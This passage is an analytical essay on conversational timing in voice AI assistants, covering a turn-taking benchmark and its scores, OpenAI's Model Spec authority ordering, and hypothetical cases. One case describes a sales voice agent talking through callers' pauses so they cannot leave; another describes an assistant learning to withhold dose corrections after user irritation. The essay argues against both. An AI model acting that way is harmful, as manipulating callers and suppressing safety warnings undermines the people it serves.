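Even within one role, the same words can require different timing. "What would I even say to her?" could be a request for advice, the start of a long thought or a rhetorical question. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, published in September 2026, proposes scoring a model's timing by the speaker's intent. Its test, TACT, contains 9,728 moments, mostly from real conversations between two people. At least three people judged the speaker's intent at each moment, and a language model's estimate counted for 30 percent of the final label. When the judges disagree, the label can be split between intents.

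The reply times below come from curves that the researchers fitted to human conversations.

| What the speaker is doing | Share of moments | Average acceptability of silence | Typical reply, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an immediate answer | 32% | 5% | 0.4 s after the turn |
| Inviting the listener to reflect | 16% | 40% | 1.9 s after |
| Asking a rhetorical question | 9% | 85% | 2.6 s after |
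| Pausing but keeping the floor | 18% | 90% | 3.0 s after |
| Inviting a murmur or help with a sentence | 15% | 45% | Usually before the turn ends |
| Abandoning a turn | 10% | 50% | 2.8 s after |

Let P(t) be the share of people who would have started to reply by time t, and let M(t) be 1 if the model has started by then and 0 if it hasn't. The timing error is

error = ∫ w(t) × (P(t) − M(t))² dt

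where w(t) gives more weight to the times that matter most for that intent. If the speaker is keeping the floor, at most 10 percent of listeners would reply within the five seconds that the test allows. At any moment, silence therefore contributes at most 0.1² = 0.01 before weighting, while having started to talk contributes at least 0.9² = 0.81. If the speaker wants an answer, silence contributes about 0.90 by the end of the five seconds, and having replied contributes almost nothing.

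The full score also covers the length of replies and harmful overlap. The best of 11 systems, GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. A program that never spoke scored 0.18 overall, but its score of 0.42 on pauses beat all seven open models. People replied within a second to 78 percent of requests for an immediate answer and 7 percent of rhetorical questions, while Moshi did so at least 95 percent of the time for both. The models also rarely spoke early when they should have. People started 63 percent of invited backchannels while the speaker was still talking, compared with 14 percent for PersonaPlex and less than 6 percent for the others.

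This scoring method moved Moshi from second place to tenth, because its quick replies no longer made up for answering when nobody wanted an answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from seventh to second when set to think for longer, but fell from first to third on its minimal thinking setting. Moshi and Gemini's longer-thinking setting account for most of the reordering, which the researchers describe as substantial. None of the other nine systems moved more than two places, and the top three scores are too close to rank with confidence.

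There is a good reason to prefer the new scores. In a separate set of 1,280 moments, they had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, compared with 0.46 for the older kind of score. But the timing formula gives its best result to the median human response, so a very predictable model could outscore people. The test also ignores what the model says. Its overlap score for talking d seconds in the middle of a clause is about

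exp(−1.2 × d)

so a two-second warning about an overdose would score 0.09 out of 1. Like the published timing rewards for training, this score gives no credit for a useful warning.

### Who has authority over timing

The company that makes a voice model trains its default behavior, and the business that deploys the model can adjust it. With GPT-Live-1, businesses set the tone, pace and style in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the caller doesn't normally see. The user can then say "stay quiet" or "stop me if I get this wrong". OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks these three parties by authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

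Safety systems are a fourth source of control. They can interrupt GPT-Live or end a call regardless of what the business or user has asked for. According to OpenAI, they can also show support resources as text, which helps the user without interrupting the conversation.

### What published rules cover

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a guideline called "Handle interruptions gracefully". If a user interrupts the assistant by accident, the assistant should continue from where it stopped. In OpenAI's example, the assistant is explaining the colours of the sky when the user says goodbye to Terry. The assistant should resume with cloudy days instead of restarting the explanation. The guideline doesn't cover the assistant interrupting the user, understandably, since OpenAI wrote it eight months before releasing GPT-Live.

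Other guidelines in that edition cover which mistakes deserve a comment. The assistant should gently correct factual errors, briefly mention when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. But OpenAI considers it condescending to tell someone who calls Massachusetts a state that it is technically a commonwealth. The assistant also shouldn't tell a student doing algebra to turn off the television. This is a sensible policy on what to mention, but a voice assistant also has to decide when to mention it. That question hardly arises in a text chat, because the assistant replies after the user has sent a complete message.

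OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. The advice on interruptions was a style rule, so OpenAI may have dropped it too.

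Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the order of authority basically unchanged. The new version warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will later decide as their decision. A voice assistant that asks "Send it now, or keep it as a draft?" after the user finishes dictating would fit this guidance well.

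Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model to handle difficult cases. An example in which a user states a dangerous dose and keeps talking would be more useful for timing, because the model would have to weigh the user's wish to finish against the harm of waiting. Better examples alone wouldn't be enough, however. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

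Other developers publish comparable documents. Microsoft released a rulebook in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules. Relying on character might suit timing, since no list of rules can cover every pause, but it makes violations harder for outsiders to identify. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach. To criticise an assistant's timing this way, they would need a rule specific enough for the assistant to break.

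### A sales agent told to keep callers talking

Suppose an insurance company writes in its voice agent's system prompt, "Keep callers talking and never leave a silence." When a caller says, "I think I'd like to..." and pauses, the agent starts describing a discount. The caller murmurs "okay, well", as people often do before saying goodbye, but the agent treats it as a backchannel and keeps talking.

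Callers need pauses to think and natural stopping points to leave politely. A sales agent that removes both makes it harder to refuse, especially for people who need longer pauses to speak. The company can argue that it pays for the agent, that human salespeople also talk a lot, and that adults can hang up. These are good arguments for a lively pace or one more offer, but not for removing those openings.

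The agent should therefore follow the company's wishes about pace, but stop talking when the caller tries to speak and let them end the call when they want to. One test of an instruction is whether the company would be willing to tell callers about it. A company could easily tell callers that its agent answers quickly, but it would be much less willing to say that the agent talks through their pauses to make it harder for them to leave.

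OpenAI's reorganised Spec seems to support the caller, because it values human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. But Newsroom America describes OpenAI's additions on this subject as defaults, and according to Constantin, developers can change most of the Spec's defaults, so the company running the assistant could claim it had merely changed one. A ban on using timing to stop people from leaving should be a firm limit instead, since callers can't object to a prompt they have never seen.

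### A user who asked for silence

Suppose a user says, "Stay quiet until I say your name," and then talks to themselves while cooking. Ten minutes later they say, "It's pouring, so I've brought the barbecue into the kitchen. The coals are still going. Bit of a headache, though." Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill people indoors, and a headache is an early symptom of poisoning.

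The assistant should interrupt with something like "Carbon monoxide. Get everyone outside now." The user probably wanted to avoid chatter and didn't mean to refuse a warning like this. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec discusses at length how to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. The case would be harder if the user had confirmed that they wanted silence even in an emergency.

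If the user replies, "I know, be quiet," the assistant would normally have to accept that. But carbon monoxide can cause confusion, so the reply is weaker evidence than usual that the user has made a considered choice, and other people may be in the house. Repeating the warning once seems justified. Ending the call would be a bad response from a safety system, because nothing else is telling the user to leave. A text message would respect the request for quiet, but someone who is cooking may not look at the screen.

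The main objection is that users can't rely on a request for silence if it has exceptions. Someone recording a podcast or sitting at a funeral may need to be certain that their phone won't speak. A mute button could silence the assistant without exception, while a spoken "stay quiet" would still allow an emergency warning. The app would have to make clear to users that the button blocks those warnings too.

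### Defaults, settings and adaptation

The best argument for a fixed default is that it protects people who never open a settings menu. It is also the easiest option to check, because researchers who test it once learn what most users will get. Its main failure is that the same timing can't suit a student who is still thinking, a caller who wonders whether anyone is there and a driver who needs quiet.

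A setting lets users decide which mistakes are worth an interruption, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. Building the technology doesn't require a huge company. *F-Actor*, by Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, trained an open full-duplex model to follow explicit instructions about its conversational behaviour using only 2,000 hours of data. The main weakness of settings is that a model may not obey them. Most of the models that researchers have told to interrupt barely changed their behaviour. An unreliable warning setting can be worse than none, because someone who has turned it on may stop checking labels.

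Learned adaptation could help when the conversation alone doesn't make the speaker's intent clear. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* found that the conversation so far left the intent ambiguous 38 percent of the time. Adding a profile of the speaker's habits, based on about 15 minutes of their other conversations, resolved more than half of these cases. However, current models hardly use such profiles. The researchers swapped the profiles of people with opposite habits, whose own timing differed by 0.23 on a scale where 0 means no difference. No model's timing changed by more than 0.024.

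Even a model that adapted well could learn the wrong lesson from a user's reactions. If someone snaps at the assistant whenever it corrects them, it may learn to stop correcting them, and then say nothing when they mistakenly plan to take six tablets a day. The assistant can easily detect annoyance, but the harm from a missing correction may appear much later, or the assistant may never receive any sign of it.

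An assistant can safely learn how long to wait before replying, because a user who keeps talking shows at once that it spoke too soon. Users should choose which ordinary mistakes it corrects. Warnings about immediate danger should be on by default. Businesses should not be able to turn them off, and the assistant should not learn to stop giving them because a user repeatedly reacts with irritation. Users should also be able to reset what the assistant has learned about them, or ask about it and hear an answer such as "I wait two seconds because you often pause".
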